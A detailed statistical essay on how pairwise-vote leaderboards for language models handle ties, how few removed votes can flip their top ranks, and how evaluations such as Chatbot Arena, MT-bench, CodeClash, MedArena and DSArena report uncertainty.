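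The one-parameter models fit Ameli and colleagues' data poorly, which supports the October study because it means closeness in strength explains only part of the variation in tie rates. But prompts can't explain all of it either. Arena draws the AI systems without regard to the prompt's difficulty, so all pairs should get easy prompts about equally often. If only prompts mattered, every pair would tie at roughly the same rate.

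The slides show tie rates for 25 leading chatbots on a scale from 15% to 40%. Chance accounts for some of this spread. If the votes were divided evenly among all possible pairs, each pair would have about 167 votes, and its tie rate would have a standard error of three percentage points. Timing may account for more of the spread, because systems released in different months received different prompts. LMArena (2025) reported substantially more hard prompts and coding in recent votes than in older ones. Similarities between the systems could explain the rest.

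The evidence suggests that many ties reflect the prompt, though they may still carry some information about the systems. Dropping ties would hardly change the order of a published ranking, so the evidence gives no strong reason to do it.

### Why the tie rates disagree

The tie rates in these studies differ widely. Ameli and colleagues report 20.4% in their paper, but in their slides they report that over a third of Arena's data are ties, which is close to the 30% to 40% in the October study.

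The most likely explanation is the "both are bad" button. In the votes that LMArena released in July 2025, each result is a win for one of the models, "tie" or "both_bad", so analysts have to decide whether to count "both_bad" as a tie. Ameli and colleagues' 1.37 million comparisons included about 280,000 ties. If they left out "both are bad" votes, adding back about 267,000 of them would raise the tie rate to a third. That number is plausible because the site collected more than two million votes in its first year, but we can't confirm it from the paper's total alone.

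The early leaderboard code merged "tie" and "both_bad" votes, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which reuses the July 2025 data, scores a tie as 0.5 and "both_bad" as 0, the same as a loss. With that scoring, the two systems' points no longer add up to the number of votes, so a Bradley–Terry fit can't use them directly.

The distinction also matters for the claim about easy prompts. A prompt that is too easy should produce ties between two good answers, while one that is too hard should produce votes against both. If an analysis counts both kinds of vote as ties, a high tie rate could come from prompts that are too easy or too hard.

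Arena's interface also changed in 2025. Visitors can now ask a follow-up question after voting, and the site draws two new models to answer it. If the first vote had a winner, both new models receive the winning answer as context. After a tie or a vote against both, each new model receives the earlier answer from its own side, so the next vote compares models that started from different conversations, and the judge may be reacting partly to the earlier answers. About 30% of the votes in the 2025 data came from these follow-ups, and one session contained 118 votes.

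Context affects some models more than others. LMArena found that all of Google's Gemini models did worse in follow-up votes, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less when the earlier answer it inherited also came from a Gemini model. Because earlier answers can affect later votes, votes from one session are not independent.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Doubts about ties affect a large share of the votes, but a ranking can also depend on a handful of individual votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which system ranks first.

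Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. With 57,477 votes, there are about 1.65 billion ways to choose just two. The researchers used a shortcut:

1. Fit the strengths to all the votes and take two systems, one above the cutoff of interest and one below it. For first place, the closest such pair is the top two.
2. For every vote on any pair, estimate how much the gap between these two systems would change without it.
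3. Remove the votes that do most to hold the gap open.
4. Refit the strengths and check whether the order has changed.

Step 2 uses calculus to estimate how removing a vote changes the lead. With only two systems, the change is about −(*s* − *p*)/*H*, where *s* is the vote's score, *p* is the expected score and *H* is the curvature used earlier for standard errors. With more systems, *H* is a matrix, so votes against other systems also affect the lead. The estimate only selects the candidates, and the refit in step 4 is exact.

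In the invented votes, A leads C by 59 Elo points. The votes that help this lead most are A's six wins over C, and removing the first lowers it by about 10 points. After five removals, A and C are level because they have each scored 19 points against the same opponents. Removing the sixth puts C ahead, so reversing the order takes 6 of the 60 votes, or 10%.

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swapped the ranks of two versions of GPT-4, released in November 2023 and January 2024. The paper is inconsistent about which version originally ranked first, but the two votes it prints are both losses by the January version. Removing a system's losses can only help it, so the November version must have been first originally.

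Both losses were upsets. In one, a visitor asked how to make Python classes that other people could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. In the other, a student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which favoured the GPT-4 answer both times and judged that a typical user would too.

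These two voters may have judged carefully, because the method would find upsets even if every vote were sincere and well considered. It selects votes with a large difference between actual and expected score, which for a strong system means losses to weak opponents. A loss to an equal system differs from expectation by 0.5, but a loss to a system 400 points lower differs by 0.91. The same arithmetic explains why there were no ties among the removed votes, since a tie can never differ from expectation by more than 0.5.

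Other positions were just as fragile. Removing three votes changed which systems were in the top five. Removing a single vote changed the top ten, and removing a different one changed the top twenty. The top three was more stable, since changing its membership required removing 29 votes.

Most of this fragility comes from narrow margins. When Huang and colleagues excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 of the remaining votes to change the leader, instead of two. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. These are still only about 0.1% of the votes, but a small percentage is less alarming than it looks.

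Consider two systems that have met *n* times without ties. If the lead is *z* standard errors, the better system has about *z*√*n* more wins than losses. Removing one of its wins reduces this margin by one, so it takes about *z*√*n* removals to level the record. For a lead that is just significant at the 5% level, *z* is 1.96:

| Votes between the two systems | Removals that level the record | Share of the votes |
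|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 196 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

The lead is equally significant in all three rows, but the share falls as the votes accumulate. The share is even smaller on a leaderboard, because the total also includes votes between other systems. So a percentage alone can't show that a ranking is unreliable. The number of removals is more informative, and two is very few.

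### Whether an interval would have warned the reader

The worst-case search by Huang and colleagues takes the recorded votes as given and removes those that most affect the ranking. Random removal would almost never pick the same votes, so the search does not measure sampling error.

Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials on Chatbot Arena, each time removing a random 1% of the votes, or about 575. The top model still ranked first in 77 of the trials. When they removed a random 0.1% instead, it stayed first in 97% of trials.

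These trials also give a rough estimate of the lead. Removing a random share α of the votes typically moves an estimate by about √(α/(1 − α)) standard errors, or a tenth of a standard error when α is 1%. If movements of that typical size changed the leader 23% of the time, the lead was about 0.07 standard errors. The trials that removed 0.1% of the votes give about 0.06. Two equally good systems would show a lead at least this large more than 90% of the time.

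A 95% interval for the difference between the top two models would therefore have run from about 1.9 standard errors below zero to 2.0 above it. Because that interval includes zero, the votes did not establish which model was better. Removing two votes changed which model ranked first without overturning a conclusion that the data supported.

Huang and colleagues reply that rankings based on intervals are fragile too. They repeated the search using Arena's older interval rule, which lets several models share first place. They had to remove 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, to change the group in first place, and the only change was that another model joined it. Any rule with a sharp boundary is sensitive to a few votes when a model lies close to the boundary, and a model that crosses it this way has hardly changed in estimated strength.

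Worst-case removal is easier to justify when a lead is significant. Intervals usually depend on the votes being independent draws from a stable population, but Arena's sessions are linked and its visitors change. If removing twenty votes from one user could reverse a significant lead, readers should know. The search finds those votes so that someone can inspect them, and it takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

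Huang and colleagues also cite a study of leaderboard manipulation in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Arena's ranking. In another study, replacing 10% of votes with coin tosses moved two models by up to five places. Both problems differ from ordinary sampling error, and a bootstrap would resample the planted votes like any others.

### Why MT-bench was sturdier

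The researchers applied the same search to several other sets of votes. The last two columns give the number of removals that changed the top model by score, and the number that changed the group in first place under the interval rule:

| Set of votes | Judge | Votes | By score | By intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
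| Vision Arena | people | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | people | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | people | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

MT-bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks with several turns each, had the sturdiest ranking. It took the removal of 92 human votes, or 2.7% of them, for Anthropic's Claude-v1 to replace GPT-4 in first place. With an AI judge, it took the removal of 40 of 2,400 votes. Across the data sets, neither people nor AI judges consistently gave sturdier rankings.

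Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench benefits from carefully designed questions and expert judges, most of them graduate students. It may also help that MT-bench includes only six models. If every pair were compared equally often, 60% of its votes would involve at least one of the top two, whereas most votes on Chatbot Arena are between other models. The leading models on MT-bench may also have been further apart. We can't tell how much each of these matters, because MT-bench differs from the arenas in all of these ways at once. Narrow margins can make a ranking fragile even without prompts or judges. In basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

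The counts are also only upper limits. The shortcut adds up the effects of single votes, so it can miss a group whose members matter little individually but a lot together, and a set smaller than 92 might exist. The random trials don't show that a lead is reliable either. MT-bench kept the same leader in all 100 trials with 1% of the votes removed, but a system leading by 0.3 standard errors, far too little to be significant, would also stay first in all 100 with a probability of almost 0.9.

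Removing single votes can't show how much the ranking depends on the choice of questions. MT-bench has about 42 human votes per question, and a different set of 80 questions could change the result even if removing a few votes would not. An evaluator could check this by removing whole questions along with all their votes, just as a bootstrap can resample whole questions.

To make arena rankings less fragile, Huang and colleagues recommend asking judges how confident they are, improving the quality of votes and filtering out prompts that don't distinguish between models. Filtering would probably also reduce ties, if easy prompts cause as many of them as the October study suggests. But the ranking would describe performance only on the remaining prompts, and a visitor whose questions are mostly easy would see larger differences between models on the leaderboard than in use.

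## How published evaluations report their rankings

A reader can check a ranking for these problems only if its publishers describe the votes and the calculation. Six evaluations from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how much they describe.

Two of the evaluations follow Arena's design with specialist voters. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to compare answers to questions about the scientific literature, and *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked clinicians to compare answers to their own medical questions. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) recruited experienced reviewers to compare AI-written reviews of research papers. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) replaced judges' votes with the results of tournaments in which programs written by language models competed in games such as poker. Sun and colleagues run DSArena, where users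 compare complete data analyses. Luo and colleagues built Ekphrasis, in which an AI judge compares written plans for images.

| Evaluation | Systems | Votes | Judges | Ties | Resampling unit | Redraws | Other summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 47 | 20,832 | researchers | half-wins | not given with the method | 100 | head-to-head win rates |
| CodeClash | 8 | 1,680 tournaments | none (game results) | last round won breaks them | tournaments | 1,000 for each of two bootstraps | win rates, rank stability |
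| MedArena | 12, of which 10 ranked | 1,571 | clinicians | rule not stated | not stated | not stated for the main intervals | Elo, win rates |
| ProReviewer | 7 | 750 in the first round, second not stated | five reviewers | half-wins | not stated | 2,000 | win rates against one system |
| Ekphrasis | 14 | 60,000 on three criteria | one AI model | left out of the fit | tasks | not stated | expected win fractions, tie rates |
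| DSArena | 12 | 2,038 | 779 users | no tie option | single votes | 500 | win rates |

Each comparison in these rankings involves only two systems, so none of them provides average ranks.

### Missing details

Published evaluations omit the resampling unit more often than any other detail, though it can change the width of the intervals considerably. In SciArena, Zhao and colleagues handle ties as LMSYS did, by entering every vote twice, and compute intervals from 100 redraws. They don't state whether they redraw the original votes or the doubled ones. At SciArena's tie rate of 8.4%, redrawing the doubled votes would make the standard error for two equal systems about a quarter too small.

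Another 587 SciArena votes, or 2.8%, were against both answers. The description of the fit covers ties but not these votes.

DSArena does not offer ties, so a user with no preference must still pick a winner. If such users choose at random, the expected score is the same as under the half-win rule, but the random choices add noise.

In CodeClash, Yang and colleagues score each tournament by which model wins more of its 15 rounds. If both models win the same number, the one that won a round most recently wins the tournament, so fewer than one tournament in 1,000 ends in a draw. An 8–7 result counts the same as 15–0, so the scoring loses some information about how close the models were.

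### A nine-point lead and a shared score

Fang, Feng and Gurevych ranked seven systems on four criteria. Two of these are actionability, which is how clearly a review tells authors what to change, and verifiability, which is how well it supports its criticisms. Their own system is also called ProReviewer. Four of the seven systems show why the intervals need a close reading:

| System | Actionability | 95% interval | Verifiability | 95% interval |
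|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 1127 | 1083–1178 | 1149 | 1102–1205 |
| TreeReview | 1015 | 915–1115 | 1158 | 1055–1261 |
| DeepReview | 1015 | 973–1059 | 940 | 893–985 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 964 | 920–1006 | 1014 | 971–1056 |

The first round compared five systems with each other. The researchers later added TreeReview and a seventh system, ReviewRL, and compared each only with ProReviewer. Because TreeReview faced only ProReviewer, its lead or deficit depends entirely on their head-to-head record.

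On verifiability, the judges preferred TreeReview in 49.2% of these comparisons and ProReviewer in 46.5%, and the other 4.3% were ties. The half-win rule gives TreeReview a score of 49.2 + 2.15 = 51.35%, which converts to the published lead of nine Elo points.

The table has no interval for that lead, but we can estimate its standard error. The widths of the two scores' intervals imply standard errors of about 53 points for TreeReview and 26 for ProReviewer. TreeReview's score is ProReviewer's score plus the gap between them, so it contains the errors of both. Subtracting the variances therefore gives the gap a standard error of √(53² − 26²), or about 46. Adding them, as for independent scores, would give 59. The estimate of 46 is only approximate because the paper doesn't explain which score or average was fixed at 1000.

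The 95% interval for TreeReview's lead then runs from about −80 to 98 points, which corresponds to an expected score between 39% and 64%. The votes therefore don't show which system writes more verifiable reviews. The two aren't necessarily equally good, because the interval includes large differences in either direction.

TreeReview's 144-point lead over AI-Scientist-v2 on verifiability should be read with more caution than its size suggests, because nobody compared the two systems directly. The lead is a prediction from the logistic curve, based on how each system did against ProReviewer and on the other first-round votes.

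On actionability, TreeReview and DeepReview both score 1015, but TreeReview's interval is more than twice as wide. Against a system rated 1000, DeepReview's interval corresponds to an expected score of 46% to 58%, and TreeReview's to 38% to 66%. DeepReview is therefore probably close to average for this group, while TreeReview could be well above or below it. Although 1015 is the best estimate for both, the two systems were never compared directly, and the true difference between them could exceed 100 points.

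ProReviewer leads both DeepReview and TreeReview by 112 points on actionability. Its interval does not overlap DeepReview's but overlaps TreeReview's by 32 points. By the same calculation as before, the lead over TreeReview has a standard error of about 45, so the lead is about 2.5 standard errors. Both leads are reasonably well supported, although a reader who checked only for overlap would doubt the one over TreeReview.

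The intervals for TreeReview and ReviewRL are also oddly symmetrical, extending equally far above and below the score, to within one point, on all four criteria. With 2,000 redraws, each percentile would have a random error of about three points, so eight intervals this symmetrical are very unlikely. The paper describes all the intervals as bootstrap intervals, but these eight probably came from a standard error instead of percentiles.

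The resampling unit matters here too. The first round collected 750 votes on 250 pairs of reviews (five pairs for each of 50 papers), an average of three votes per pair. If votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.4, the standard errors would be about a third larger than for independent votes. Resampling whole papers would account for this, but the researchers don't state whether they did so.

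### What 98% agreement measures

CodeClash is much more explicit about its uncertainty. Yang and colleagues ran ten tournaments in each of six games for each of the 28 pairs of models, or 60 tournaments per pair. They used tournaments as the unit of analysis because rounds within a tournament are not independent, and one model often wins nearly all of them. Treating the 25,200 rounds as independent could have made the standard errors almost four times too small.

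Their first bootstrap redraws the 1,680 tournaments 1,000 times, refits the strengths each time and compares the new order with the original one.

The second is a parametric bootstrap, which keeps 60 tournaments for each pair and simulates their results from the fitted probabilities. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a rating of 1389 and GPT-5 has 1360, so Claude should win 54% of their tournaments. On average, it wins 32 or 33 of the 60 simulated tournaments, with a standard deviation of about four. The refitting and comparison are the same as before.

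| Measure | Redrawn tournaments | Simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the original order | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Original leader still first | 89.6% | 83.9% |
| Kendall's τ with the original ranking | 0.966 | 0.956 |

The two bootstraps give similar results, which suggests that the fitted model does not badly misstate the sampling error. Both refit the same logistic curve, so they don't test whether that curve is right. The simulated results also assume that a pair has the same win probability in every tournament. But Claude leads GPT-5 by 442 points in Core War, a game between small programs that share a computer's memory, and trails it by 351 in poker.

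Pairwise order agreement is the share of the 28 pairs that keep their original order, averaged over redraws. An agreement of 98.3% means that, on average, about one pair changes order every two redraws. Kendall's τ is twice the agreement minus one, so it gives the same information.

The figure is high mainly because most of the models are far apart. In 23 of the 28 pairs, the gap is at least 75 points, or about three standard errors. These pairs almost never change order, so they alone bring agreement to about 82%. Most of the uncertainty is in the other five pairs. For example, Claude's lead over GPT-5 is only about 1.1 standard errors, and GPT-5's lead over o3 is about 0.7.

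If the top two models were exactly equal and the order of every other pair were certain, the top pair would keep its order in half the redraws, and the average agreement would be 27.5 out of 28 pairs, or 98.2%. An agreement of 98% is therefore possible even when the top two models are equally likely to rank first. The share of redraws with the same leader, which CodeClash reports, is a more useful measure of how certain first place is.

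The redraws centre on the estimated strengths, so neither percentage is the probability that the ranking is correct. The figure is also not the chance that a redraw reproduces the whole ranking. Redraws put about half a pair out of order on average, so up to 48% of them could differ from the original ranking in at least one pair.

Both bootstraps also describe new tournaments in the same six games. Claude beats GPT-5 on the separate ratings for three games and loses on the other three:

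| Game | Claude's lead over GPT-5, Elo points |
|---|---|
| Core War | 442 |
| BattleSnake | 131 |
| RobotRumble | 130 |
| RoboCode | −48 |
| Halite | −114 |
| Poker | −351 |

Claude leads GPT-5 by an average of 32 points across the six games. The standard error of this lead is about 26 for new tournaments in the same games, but about 110 for a new set of games, because the lead varies so much between games. The evidence that Claude would lead in a new set of games is therefore very weak, and six games are too few to estimate this uncertainty precisely.

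### Whether agreement between summaries is informative

CodeClash's win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings give the same order because its schedule is balanced. The MedArena ranking is a less certain case. Wu and colleagues publish Elo ratings, Bradley–Terry ratings and win rates for the same ten models:

| Model | Elo | Bradley–Terry | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1102 | 1139 | 58.1% |
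| GPT-4o | 1072 | 1119 | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Sonar | 1009 | 1041 | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1008 | 1031 | 41.4% |
| o3-mini | 981 | 1011 | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 986 | 1004 | 38.2% |
| o1 | 977 | 987 | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 982 | 976 | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 902 | 882 | 23.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 979 | 810 | 20.0% |

Bradley–Terry, Elo and the win rates all put the same two models at the top. Of the 45 pairs of models, Bradley–Terry orders five differently from Elo and three differently from the win rates.

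The agreement between MedArena's win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings adds little support for the ranking. MedArena draws its pairs at random, so the schedule is roughly balanced, and with a balanced schedule the two measures should nearly agree whatever the clinicians prefer. The balance is only rough because two models joined about a month after the launch and the 1,571 votes, spread over 66 pairs, average only about 24 per pair. Wu and colleagues don't list the number of votes for each model, so readers can't tell how uneven the schedule was.

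Gemini 1.5 Flash is last by Bradley–Terry and win rate but eighth by Elo, 77 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model starts with an Elo rating of 1000. With *K* = 4, a model that scores about 20% against average opponents loses a little over one point per vote, so a fall of 21 points takes roughly 20 votes. Gemini 1.5 Flash's rating of 979 therefore mostly reflects the starting value.

The intervals confirm that the model had few votes. Its Bradley–Terry interval is the widest of the ten, extending 234 points below the estimate and 141 above. Its Elo interval is the narrowest, extending only 18 points below and 15 above, because a few small updates can't move the rating far in any redraw. The narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that the rating is precise. As the wide Bradley–Terry interval correctly indicates, either this model or Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be the weakest.

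Clinicians could vote for a tie or for neither answer, but the method description omits how the calculations treat these votes. The ten win rates average 38%. If each of these votes counted as half a win for both models, random pairing would be very unlikely to produce an average so far below 50%, so the win rates almost certainly count them as non-wins. If the models had similar numbers of votes, about a quarter of the votes had no winner.

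This may explain why o3-mini ranks fifth by Bradley–Terry but seventh by win rate. It could have tied more often than the systems ranked near it, or been paired with stronger opponents. Readers could tell which from the tie rule and a table of counts.

MedArena also reports three different Bradley–Terry ratings for its leader: 1110 in the text, 1128 in the main table and 1139 in the supplement. The text ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro second, but neither table includes it. MedArena does not explain these differences, which may come from separate versions of the data or the analysis.

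Wu and colleagues test each model against the one ranked just below it. Only GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3.1 Sonar is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.047). With nine such tests, Holm's correction would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0056, so no adjacent pair is clearly separated.

DSArena is a better test of whether the schedule matters, because users choose one of the two models themselves and the number of votes per model ranges from 102 to 551. Win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings could therefore differ a lot, but they disagree on only two of the 66 pairs:

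| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1465 | 1395–1528 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking | 1463 | 1401–1525 | 46.5% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1411 | 1373–1444 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1400 | 1361–1434 | 38.9% |

In both cases, the gap in ratings is far smaller than its sampling error, so differences in opponents had little effect on the DSArena order. Readers can see this only because Sun and colleagues printed the ratings, votes and wins side by side.

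Sun and colleagues also give an interval for the difference between the top two models, which shows whether first place is secure more directly than two separate intervals would. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, with a 95% interval of 73 to 196. The redraws treat votes by the same user as independent, but users cast about 2.6 votes each, so the correct interval could be slightly wider.

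### Decisive votes and ties side by side

Luo and colleagues fit Ekphrasis strengths only to the votes that had a winner. They keep the ties for separate checks and publish the tie rate for each of their three criteria, with 20,000 votes per criterion:

| Criterion | Tie rate | Same winner after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 13.3% | 82% |
| Expressiveness | 9.9% | 80% |
| Novelty | 10.3% | 89% |

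The tie rate helps readers interpret the size of a lead. GPT-5.4 has an expected win fraction of 78% on usefulness, which corresponds to a lead of 220 Elo points. If it ties as often as the average model, counting each tie as half a win gives it a score of 0.867 × 78% + 6.6%, or 74%, which corresponds to a lead of 184 points. A single tie rate for each criterion does not show whether some pairs tie much more often than others.

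The last column of the table suggests that the tie rate understates how often the judge has no stable preference. When Luo and colleagues showed the judge some pairs again in the opposite order, a fifth of the decisive verdicts on expressiveness changed winner, twice the tie rate. The fit counts these verdicts as full wins even though they depend on which plan came first. Because the main evaluation randomises the order, they behave much like coin tosses and pull the strengths together, as half-wins would. Dropping the official ties therefore leaves many near-ties in the data.

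Reporting both versions matters even more in the paper's check against human preferences. The researchers used an image generator to draw some of the plans, and people compared the images without seeing the text. The human majority had a preference on 147 pairs and agreed with the text-based ranking on 142 of them, or 96.6%. On another 11 pairs, the majority voted for a tie. Counting those ties as failures to agree lowers the figure to 89.9%, and counting them as half gives 93.4%. Because the 96.6% figure leaves out the ties, it is the wrong one for predicting how often people would agree with the ranking on a typical pair of images.

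The Ekphrasis intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they are 90% intervals and also need converting before comparison with the others. A 95% interval from the same redraws would be about 19% wider.

The order at the top depends partly on how the researchers combine the three criteria. For the headline ranking, they divide the differences between models on each criterion by the standard deviation across models, then average the three results. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first with 0.96, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.92. In another table, they do the same within each of four types of task and average those results, which puts GPT-5.4 ahead by 0.85 to 0.82.

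### Human votes and AI votes

The choice of judge can change a ranking more than the treatment of ties does. Sun and colleagues had three AI models vote on 500 of the DSArena comparisons, and each agreed with the human vote about two thirds of the time. Zhao and colleagues found similar agreement on scientific questions, where their best AI judge matched 65.1% of the human votes.

On the 500 DSArena comparisons, the rankings from the AI votes had rank correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking from the human votes, where 1 would mean identical orders. Sampling error explains some of this, because each model received only about 83 votes. But the AI judges and the users also seem to favor different qualities. In 37 comparisons, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while the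 users chose it 41% of the time.
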